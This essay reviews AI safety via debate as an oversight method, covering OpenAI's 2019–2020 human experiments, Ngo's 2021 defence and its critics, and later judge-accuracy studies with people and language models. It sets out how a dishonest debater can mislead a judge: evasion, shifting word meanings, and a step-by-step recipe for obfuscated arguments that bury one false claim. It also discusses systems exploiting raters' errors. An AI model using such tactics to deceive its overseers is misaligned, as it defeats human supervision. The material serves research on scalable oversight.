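# Richard Ngo's "Why I'm excited about Debate" (2021) and what later experiments showed

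## Debate as a safety method and OpenAI's experiments with people, 2018 to 2020

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, who reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). During 2019 and 2020 an OpenAI team tested it with people as debaters and judges, and in December 2020 the team described a failure that it did not know how to fix. About three weeks later the researcher Richard Ngo defended the approach despite that result in a short post, "Why I'm excited about Debate".

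Debate targets a weakness in training models on human judgments. When nobody can write down exactly what counts as a good answer, developers have people rate the model's outputs and train the model to earn high ratings. The ratings help only as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, their report on the 2019 experiments, compare the situation to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. They also mention an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned a wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional video clip shown to the human evaluator. Scalable oversight is the search for better ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

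### The rules of the game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Irving and colleagues proposed to train the debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself, as programs for Go and chess had done. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate.

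The rules don't require either debater to defend a falsehood, and both may open with the same answer. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign an honest debater to argue for the correct answer and a dishonest debater to argue for a wrong one. If the honest side beats every dishonest strategy, a model that learns to win should learn to be honest.

The hope rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false account at every point, while the opponent needs only one flaw that the judge can see. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

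Their example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, and doesn't have to survey everything there is to know about the two places. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because changing the argument counts as conceding.

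### Why one line of argument can stand for many

Suppose a debate lasts 6 statements, with 10 possible replies at each step. That makes 10⁶, or a million, complete lines of argument, and the judge reads only one. That line is informative because the debaters chose it while trying to win. If Alice's opening answer is wrong, some line of argument contains a challenge she cannot meet, and Bob will steer towards it. If Bob does his best and finds no such challenge, the judge has reason to think none exists. This reasoning depends on Bob's skill at searching. Beth Barnes, one of the main researchers on the OpenAI experiments, similarly told Filan in an April 2021 podcast interview that a transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser would have raised the relevant criticisms.

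Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, even if finding the proof is very hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most theorists believe, much more, including perfect play in many board games.

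In the formal version, a polynomial-time algorithm H replaces the human judge. If a single model answers question q with supporting evidence x, and H checks it, the system can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. Adding an opponent changes the form to "there is an x such that for every reply y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the class becomes PSPACE. So a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in PSPACE by judging a debate with optimal play, but only questions in NP by checking a single model's answer.

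Counting primes shows how debate reduces the judge's work. Alice states how many primes there are below roughly a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about only one number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later found that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

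Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, an assumption that turned out to matter a great deal. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that a winning honest strategy may exist without training being able to find it. In their model, a few misjudged debates can also cause several times as many errors in what the debaters learn.

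The one formal experiment of 2018 used images of handwritten digits rather than language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of images when its opponent had to name the false digit beforehand, and on 74.4% when it did not. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport them, a protection that a debate in words does not have.

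When OpenAI announced the paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), it conceded that people might be poor judges, either because they cannot follow even the simplest disputed point or because they believe what they want to believe. Testing this required experiments with people.

### Debates between people

Language models of the time could not argue well enough to take part, so experts who knew more physics than the judges played the debaters. This difference in knowledge represented the gap between a future AI system and its human overseer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate. They chose this high threshold because a small statistical edge would not have shown that honesty has a systematic advantage.

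Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. The team had also tried reading-comprehension questions, with debaters who saw the whole text and judges who saw only quotations. They preferred the physics problems because the judge has to cope with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as the overseer of a very capable system would. Attentive judges often got the problems wrong, while the debaters could be sure of the answer. The problems also needed little mathematics, where the team already expected debate to work.

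At first the debaters exchanged free text in messages of up to 350 characters, and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The team worried that these workers were rushing. But the debates still did not work reliably with very smart and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with new ones. Sometimes the dishonest debater broke the problem down in a misleading way and then filled in the pieces with individually true statements. The judge lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the exchange never narrowed to the flaw in the dishonest argument.

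The team responded by making the debates more structured. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede or contest an objection, and the next round dealt only with one contested objection. The judge decided the debate on the final, narrow round. Under a later refinement, a debater who wanted to choose the next subject had to give up a small part of the score. An honest debater who knew where the lie was would recover the loss, but one who was merely stalling would not.

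Narrowing the dispute exposed a different trick, which exploits ambiguous words. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7), because three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks the count of three, the debater says that "between" includes the endpoints, so 2, 3 and 5 all qualify. If the opponent attacks the count of two, the debater gives the same defence, so 5 and 7 qualify and 5 is counted twice. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it, and the dishonest side used whichever meaning suited it. A judge who sees one narrow round at a time will rarely notice the shift.

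Cross-examination stops this. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the argument since then. If the opponent asks what "between 5 and 10" means, the copy may answer that it excludes 5. The count of two is then false, and the honest debater attacks it. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class in which the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long.

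Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human version used substitutes. The debaters could agree to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer was surprising, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds could answer in the debater's place. Barnes and colleagues found the rule promising in several practical examples, but this is weaker evidence than a measured gain in the judges' accuracy.

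By August 2020 the team felt ready for determined opponents. Barnes advertised for outsiders skilled in "argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI paid $30 an hour. Judges had five minutes for the final round. To qualify, they had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would be careful readers who still needed the debaters' help.

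### The obfuscated arguments problem

The new rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but Barnes had already met another difficulty in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not say where.

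On 23 December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often create obfuscated arguments on purpose. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer that contains an error neither debater can locate. If the argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, both debaters know that some step must fail because the conclusion is wrong, but they don't know which. An honest debater who must challenge one step has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater, and training on those verdicts would reward obfuscation.

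Telling the judge to be more suspicious does not solve the problem. If the judge distrusts any long argument that the other debater says has a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater can discredit an honest argument of 100 steps by making the same claim. Spot checks barely distinguish the honest argument from a dishonest one, because a random step is sound every time in the first and 99 times in 100 in the second. The judge would have to check most of the steps, which is the work that debate was meant to avoid.

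To build such an argument for a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. Each assertion can be split the same way using a new unsettled statement, which hides the single error among 4 claims, then 8, then 16. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and the honest debater has less than a 1 in 100 chance of picking out the false one.

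Real arguments are messier than that. An expert may well sense that something is wrong but have trouble conveying the suspicion to a layperson, especially when it comes from having worked through many similar problems. Honest arguments also look long and fragile once a debater spells them out. When Barnes and Christiano partly expanded two honest physics arguments, each already had about 20 to 30 claims.

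Barnes and Christiano said that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They noted that Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier, and that their own contribution was to see it arise in ordinary-language debates between people. But Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated the problem by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged from reading them that a practised debater could produce them in general. She was still pessimistic and thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

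Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate judge can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be small, or fail only when many of its steps fail. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. If a debater says that 50 do, one wrongly counted paper overturns the result, and the opponent has to check all 50. If the debater says that two thirds do and the claim is false, about a quarter of those papers must be wrongly counted, so a single random check catches the lie about 1 time in 4.

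If debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can solve only problems in MA, rather than PSPACE or NEXP. MA is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness, so the whole proof must be short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that short or that robust. They suggested either restricting debate to arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or finding some way to trust what a model has learned from data without debating each case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later took the first approach.

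They expected the same limit to apply to iterated amplification, the approach of Christiano's that debate grew out of. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the next model to imitate this whole process, and repeat. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. Barnes explained in a comment on the post that an overseer cannot always distinguish a tree of questions with this flaw from a good one without unpacking the entire tree.

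## What Ngo argued in January 2021, and the objections

Ngo (2021) called debate "probably the most exciting existing safety research direction" in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, posted on 15 January 2021. He has worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and later as a researcher at OpenAI. He had thought much less of debate when he first read about it, and he wrote the post to explain what had changed his mind. He made nine points: three about how people will use advanced AI, three about how debate works, and three about how to judge a safety method. The last group includes his answer to Barnes and Christiano. Several readers objected in the comments, and their exchanges with him clarify how much he expected of debate.

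### Why answering questions might be enough

The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. Debate trains systems to answer questions, and a common objection was that such systems would lose out economically to agents, which carry out tasks themselves. Ngo first argued that this hardly matters for the two uses he considered most important. One is science and technology, where he thought almost all the value lies in high-level concepts, which people could put into practice with the help of narrower AI. The other is safety research. He argued that a question-answering system that did what people intended could help them work out how to build safe agents, and could predict and prevent misbehaviour by unsafe ones, so even a small lead over agents would be very helpful.

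Later that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AGI threatens humanity's survival, objected to this reliance on question-answering. His comments appear in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), a document by Ngo with comments by Yudkowsky and others. Yudkowsky argued that a system that writes plans without carrying them out becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a motor, so its thinking can hardly differ much from an agent's. He asked which restricted set of questions would have answers that were enough to save the world but didn't require a dangerously general reasoner.

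Ngo came closest to an answer in March 2022, in Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He argued that evolution adapted people much more for gathering resources and fighting than for mathematics or alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. AI might therefore surpass people at research before it surpasses them at seeking power. Filan objected that good safety research requires planning and an awareness of people, which together may be enough for a system to start treating people as means to its ends. Ngo agreed that this was a reason not to tell a system to solve alignment and then wait for the solution. If so, people have to supervise the research as it happens, and they need a method such as debate to do it.

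Ngo had also doubted that debate addressed the most dangerous systems. He expected question-answering AGIs to be fairly safe anyway, and if developers used debate only as a final stage of training, it might not override unsafe motivations that a system had already acquired. His second argument for debate was that it could still make question-answering systems more capable, and so more competitive. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a good grasp of language, but users had trouble getting specific answers from it. Developers could fine-tune such a model with reward modelling, in which a second model learns to predict people's ratings and supplies the reward, but each rating would take a person a long time if the question was complex. Judging a debate is simpler than deciding whether a whole answer is good, so people could give more feedback in the same time.

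The third point depends least on the theory. Ngo argued that people who give an agent an important task will ask it to describe its plans and intentions, question any details they distrust, and check its answers with other AIs. He wanted all AGIs to have the skills this takes, even if developers rely mainly on another safety method. The second AI must still look hard for faults in the first one's answers. Debate training rewards it for finding them, but an ordinary request for a second opinion may not.

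### The Go analogy

Ngo originally thought debate was impractical because debates between people are so poor at reaching the truth. In his fourth point, he instead compares debate to the board game Go. If two very strong players finish a game from a given position, the result is good evidence about who wins from there. It is also evidence about all the games they did not play, because the loser would have chosen a refutation of the winner's moves if there had been one. A debate can work the same way if the judge is strict, so that whoever loses the one line of argument debated loses the whole question.

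Such strictness would make little sense in debates between people, because they cannot search the other lines of argument well enough for one slip to discredit a whole case. Human debates therefore rarely punish small errors, and the errors can compound. Ngo suggests imagining a debate where each side can consult a large team of experts before every argument. The other side would then catch most small mistakes, and the judge could reasonably treat one as a deliberate lie.

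An honest debater might still lose through an innocent slip. Ngo proposes running the debate many times, which is easy with AI systems. If the honest side wins 70% of single debates, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 92% chance of winning most of 11 debates. But repetition helps only the side already more likely to win. The honest debater usually loses against a long obfuscated argument, so a majority vote over many debates makes the wrong verdict almost certain.

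The analogy also led Ngo to prefer debate to recursive reward modelling, in which developers train AI assistants to help people evaluate the next, more capable AI, and then repeat the process. As Ngo described it, this requires running a tree of agents that answer subquestions. With ten subquestions to each question and three levels of subquestions, the bottom level holds 1,000 questions, while a debate follows a single path down the tree. He noted that the researcher Jan Leike seemed to have much shallower trees in mind, which would narrow the gap. He also granted that recursive reward modelling can train agents that act in the world, but this mattered less to him than it once had because he now thought question-answering systems could do the most important work.

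Charlie Steiner, commenting on Ngo's post, thought the Go example showed why debate falls short. Go has simple rules, and everyone knows how to score a finished game, so people only need help searching the enormous tree of possible games. Debate would work similarly only if people knew the rules of argument just as well and could always recognise a good argument. A strong search will find any exploitable weaknesses they have. Developers could try to repair these weaknesses, perhaps by giving judges computer assistants, but Steiner thought that the repairs would then provide all of the alignment, and debate would contribute only "a fancy search for high-approval actions". A debater might also make it impossible for the opponent to win by changing how the judge thinks, whereas no Go player can place a stone that rearranges the board to that effect.

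Another commenter, Rafael Harth, took this as an objection only to debates on moral questions. He suggested training debaters on physics or mathematics and eventually asking them for a provably secure way to align AI. Steiner replied that defining "alignment" is itself a moral question. He was also unsure that debate would work even if people had an agreed definition and a finished program to compare with it, because some style of argument might still win by what people would consider cheating. Ngo answered that he was less excited about using debate to check a finished program than about using it to assess candidate training methods and research paradigms. He expected a large cluster of techniques to produce safe AGI, and hoped that debate would make them easier to find. That is an easier task, since one good technique out of many would be enough. But a person would still have to recognise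 a good technique from the arguments for it, and Steiner doubted how well people would judge such arguments.

### Reasoning and the limits of the judge

Ngo's fifth point draws on the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier. He first summarised them as saying that humans evolved explicit reasoning mainly to win arguments rather than to learn about the world. On this view, people often reason badly because evolution favoured some errors, such as overconfidence in one's own claims. Yet people can reason about complex scientific subjects. Ngo concluded that debate might lead to the truth fairly well even if the training incentives were not quite right. He added that, for existential safety, reasoning need only be good enough to detect catastrophes, which should be much easier than settling every subtle question.

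Yudkowsky called the evolutionary claim "obviously false". Suppose a mutation lets one person be swayed by a new, more sophisticated type of argument. Nobody else finds such arguments convincing yet, so the mutation doesn't help its carrier persuade anyone. It may even hurt, because the carrier will misjudge what convinces others. The ability to recognise good arguments must therefore have spread because it was useful for something other than persuasion. Yudkowsky added that if arguments had served only to sway people, there would be no reason for the kind that sways them to also work for building a spaceship.

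Ngo agreed that reasoning is not arbitrary and edited the post to make the claim more precise. The new version says that reasoning developed through a contest in which arguers tried to convince listeners, and listeners tried to tell more correct arguments from less correct ones. This answers Yudkowsky's objection but weakens the support for debate. On this account, listeners kept arguments tied to the truth, but they were about as intelligent as the arguers, whereas a person judging superhuman debaters would be at a large disadvantage.

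Yudkowsky's other comment on Ngo's post is about this disadvantage. He imagined an AI that outputs English sentences, which a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful they seem. He set aside the chance that the AI has other goals or plots to seize the rating button, and asked what would go wrong if it only sought the highest rating for each sentence. He argued that people can reliably tell good arguments from bad only up to a certain intensity of search for highly rated sentences. This ability evolved among persuaders of human intelligence, and he expected it to fail against an AI that searched much harder.

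He explained the problem with a simple model. Let V be the true value of a sentence, U its rating and D = U − V the error in the rating. Whoever picks the sentence with the highest U selects for a high V and a high D at the same time. If V and D are independent and normally distributed, and all three quantities average zero, the expected true value of a sentence with rating u is

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)).

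When V and the error both have a variance of 1, a sentence rated 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If the error's variance is 10 instead, a sentence rated 11 has an expected true value of only 1, which is still above average, and the other 10 points are error.

Yudkowsky expected real cases to be worse, because ratings are less reliable for some kinds of sentence than for others. A wider search is more likely to reach a kind whose ratings are badly wrong. His example is an early search engine that looked for recipes by counting how often a page contained the word "omelet". This worked until spammers filled their pages with the word.

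Ngo accepted the whole argument and saw it as a reason to favour debate, because he hoped debate would raise the maximum complexity of the arguments people can reliably evaluate. In Yudkowsky's model, if an opponent's criticism reduced the variance of the error from 10 to 1, a rating of 11 would imply an expected true value of 5.5. But the opponent is also searching for whatever sways the judge, so its criticism could just as well increase the error. Ngo conceded that debate would fail at some point. He hoped this would happen only after people had used debate to find a more scalable way to solve alignment, but he had no strong intuitions about whether that hope was justified.

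Another option would be to train a model only to roughly human level and run many copies of it, so that the search never gets too strong. A commenter named Ofer warned that this may be harder than training a stronger model. He quoted Yudkowsky's earlier remark that it is harder to build a program that imitates the Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar can't tell the difference than to build one that beats him. Similarly, a network that performs at human level and does what people intend may be a narrower target than one that gets top ratings by breaking the person who gives them.

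William_S, a commenter on Ngo's post, proposed limiting what the judge sees. He did not expect an AI to win by exploiting the judge if it could output only single steps of a mathematical proof and a person checked each step without seeing the previous ones. A proof can answer a more complex question without its steps becoming more complex. He thought debate on arbitrary questions might work if developers could split ordinary arguments in the same way, but he found it hard to know whether they could. Ngo did not reply. OpenAI's experiments had already run into two obstacles to the idea: words that change their meaning between rounds, and obfuscated arguments.

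### A test from human evolution

For his sixth point, Ngo asks of any safety method whether it would have made humans safer if someone had applied it over evolutionary timescales. He breaks this down into four requirements:

- The method works on AI that developers build by optimising a large neural network, without any deeper insight into cognition.
- It still works when the agents are generally intelligent.
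- It still works in very complex environments.
- It works even if a long period of earlier training has given the agent unsafe traits.

Ngo thought that debate met the first three requirements and that most other safety techniques did not. He compared meeting the fourth to removing a goal as deeply ingrained as the human survival instinct while avoiding deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because doing so serves a different goal. He was not convinced that debate could do this, and he didn't think any other technique could either.

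This gap affects his own proposal. The models he wanted to improve through debate, such as GPT-3, have already been trained at length on text. Debate would make them safe only if that training had not given them dangerous goals, and he expected that question-answering systems would lack such goals.

### Ngo's answer to the obfuscated arguments problem

Ngo's seventh point is that debate encourages experiments. He regarded debate as one type of iterated amplification, but thought the more specific idea was better for research because more people could investigate it, while many ideas in the field are too abstract to test. The adversarial set-up also makes people think about how someone might exploit the rules. He gave OpenAI's work on cross-examination as an example of what this had produced, and the discovery of obfuscated arguments is another.

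In his eighth point, Ngo explained why that problem did not discourage him much. The physics questions were deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with physics doctorates. Even someone who can solve such a problem one way often can't evaluate a different approach. He therefore thought the confusing transcripts were weak evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Top physicists with relevant expertise also had not tried to answer the misleading arguments, and he thought they might succeed after a few weeks of practice.

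These are fair limits on evidence from a small number of physics debates. But the problem Barnes and Christiano described remains, because their method for constructing an obfuscated argument works in any subject with statements neither debater can settle. More knowledgeable debaters could settle more of these statements, but people would presumably also ask them harder questions.

Ngo also observed that the debaters could not make empirical predictions. In his very rough summary of intellectual history, people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, and the scientific and industrial revolutions came soon after they began to rely on predictions as well. Some of OpenAI's questions would have been easy to test. For example, anyone who doubts an argument about a floating ice cube can melt one and look at the water level. In the recipe for obfuscated arguments,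 a test that settled the doubtful statement A would show which of the two assertions was false. But a dishonest debater would try to choose a statement that nobody can test in time.

Ngo's ninth point is that OpenAI had asked too much of debate by trying to access everything a model knows. People can't access everything a human expert knows, even when the expert cooperates fully, because much expertise consists of finely honed intuitions. Ngo wasn't sure what success would mean. He thought reliable access to part of a model's knowledge would already be useful.

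Ngo wrote that researchers also knew beforehand that debate fails on some problems, such as cryptographic functions whose solutions are very hard to find. If answering a question requires a secret key that neither debater can work out, the judge can't learn the answer from their debate. Ngo considered it an open question how many of the most interesting problems are like this. He was hopeful that debate would work on questions about harmful actions, because these actions have verifiable consequences that debaters could cite as evidence.

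Partial access is less useful if the judge can't tell which answers to trust, as with obfuscated arguments. Evidence that an action is harmful may also arrive too late, unless a small trial or an early sign can reveal the harm beforehand.

### What Ngo said afterwards

In September 2021, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo wrote that most of his probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards without being confined to bounded tasks. He thought that iterated amplification would make this less likely by improving training on bounded tasks. But it did not seem to him to tackle "head-on" the hardest case, which was aligning the open-ended agents themselves. Since he had classed debate as a type of amplification, the same limit presumably applies to it. He believed that this danger was a long way off,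 because feedback on long-term actions in the real world comes slowly. Yudkowsky commented that he did not expect iterated amplification to exist before the world ended.

By the time of Filan's interview in March 2022, Ngo wanted every alignment proposal to show which part of it prevents optimisation from leading to bad outcomes, instead of merely redirecting it. He thought amplification contained two promising ideas, that imitating people can be powerful without being equally dangerous and that splitting up tasks makes good use of human abilities. Debate shares the second idea, but it trains models to win rather than to imitate people. Ngo named debate, amplification and reward modelling as possible ways to automate practical alignment research by giving AI systems better feedback. Using AI to help with safety research was still the general plan that excited him, but he could not point to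 any specific proposal he thought would work.

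## Does a debate help the judge? Experiments from 2022 to 2026

Ngo hoped that debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments than they can manage alone. From 2022, several research groups tested a simpler version of this idea, that judges answer questions more accurately after a debate. As in OpenAI's physics debates, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the judges' mistakes. The results varied widely depending on what the judge could see and what the researchers compared debate with.

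### The reading test and the comparisons

Much of this work uses QuALITY, a reading test whose passages are mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. On its hard questions, most people who had 45 seconds with the story answered wrongly, while people with unlimited time answered correctly. Debate experiments usually keep two of the four answer options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

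In the usual set-up, the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot. The hidden story stands in for the expert knowledge in OpenAI's physics debates. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which software checks against the story. General knowledge is little help because the stories are fiction.

Researchers most often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Consultancy represents a bad case of training on human ratings, where the rater can't distinguish a true answer from a false one that sounds good. Some studies also include a judge who answers without help, or one who can read the whole story and whose accuracy gives a rough upper limit.

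### Debates written by people

The first two studies found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers argued for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions and picked up to three snippets of the story as evidence. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could look at the story during that time, so the time limit stood in for information asymmetry. On about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, the snippets raised accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding the arguments brought no further gain (71.7%). Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

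The writers in that study had not replied to each other, as debaters are supposed to, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They selected 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. Both studies were hard tests of debate, because a judge who can search the story needs debaters less.

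Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judges altogether and recruited better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. A judge who continued *t* times and finished with probability *p* on the right answer scored

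log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1, while one who puts 95% on the wrong answer scores about −4.3 before the penalty for extra rounds. The rule therefore rewards judges for stating their real confidence and stopping once they have learned enough.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the researchers estimated the upper limit at about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by always answering 50%. The team added consultancy four months after it began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time, which weakens the comparison.

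In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judges failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater left out important evidence. Michael and colleagues expected more skilled advisers to make the first problem worse and the second better. They acknowledged that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that their own debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would work.

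When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for people. It was also less convincing than people when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

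### Debates between models

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debates lasted three rounds and 900 words at most. Model judges answered 48% of questions correctly without help, 54% after consultancies and 76% after debates. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88%. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. When they chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was a weak argument from the honest side.

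Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. In the main method, a model wrote several versions of a statement, often 16, and a second model that had not read the story picked the version most likely to convince the judge. The researchers then rated 20 debaters in a tournament, as chess players are rated. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, and judges were more accurate after their debates. Among consultants, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped the dishonest ones more, and judges became less accurate.

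This result bears on Yudkowsky's objection that a strong enough search for whatever people rate highly will mostly find things they rate highly by mistake. A modest search made a lone adviser more misleading but debates more informative. But picking the best of 16 statements is a much weaker search than training a model to win, and the judges could rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warned that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods.

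An overseer can be weaker than an AI system even when no text is hidden from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, used nine sets of questions. In six of them, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that same model and three weaker ones.

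Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its advantage over a judge answering alone was inconsistent. When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all of them did better still when they could read the text. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did better alone. Judges were again more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but the effect was smaller than in the QuALITY experiments.

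Kenton and colleagues regarded consultancy as a weak comparison because the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser defends the answer it would choose itself. On the text-only questions without hidden text, the adviser, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge could reach 84% by always agreeing with it. The adviser convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent argues against the model's choice, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

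The trade-off can be worthwhile even if the judge's overall accuracy doesn't improve. Suppose a model gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. A judge who approves 90% of both kinds gives about 77 correct verdicts and approves about 14 wrong answers. After a debate, the judge might approve 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. That gives about 75 correct verdicts, but the judge approves 8 wrong answers instead of 14. If developers train the model on these verdicts, they reward fewer wrong answers.

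### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject about which judges already had opinions, unlike the stories in the QuALITY experiments. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies.

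Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 percentage points. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by about 7 points but raised that of sceptics by 5. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while the difference of just under 5 points among sceptics was not statistically significant. Relying on one adviser was riskiest when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. About half of these judges switched to the wrong answer.

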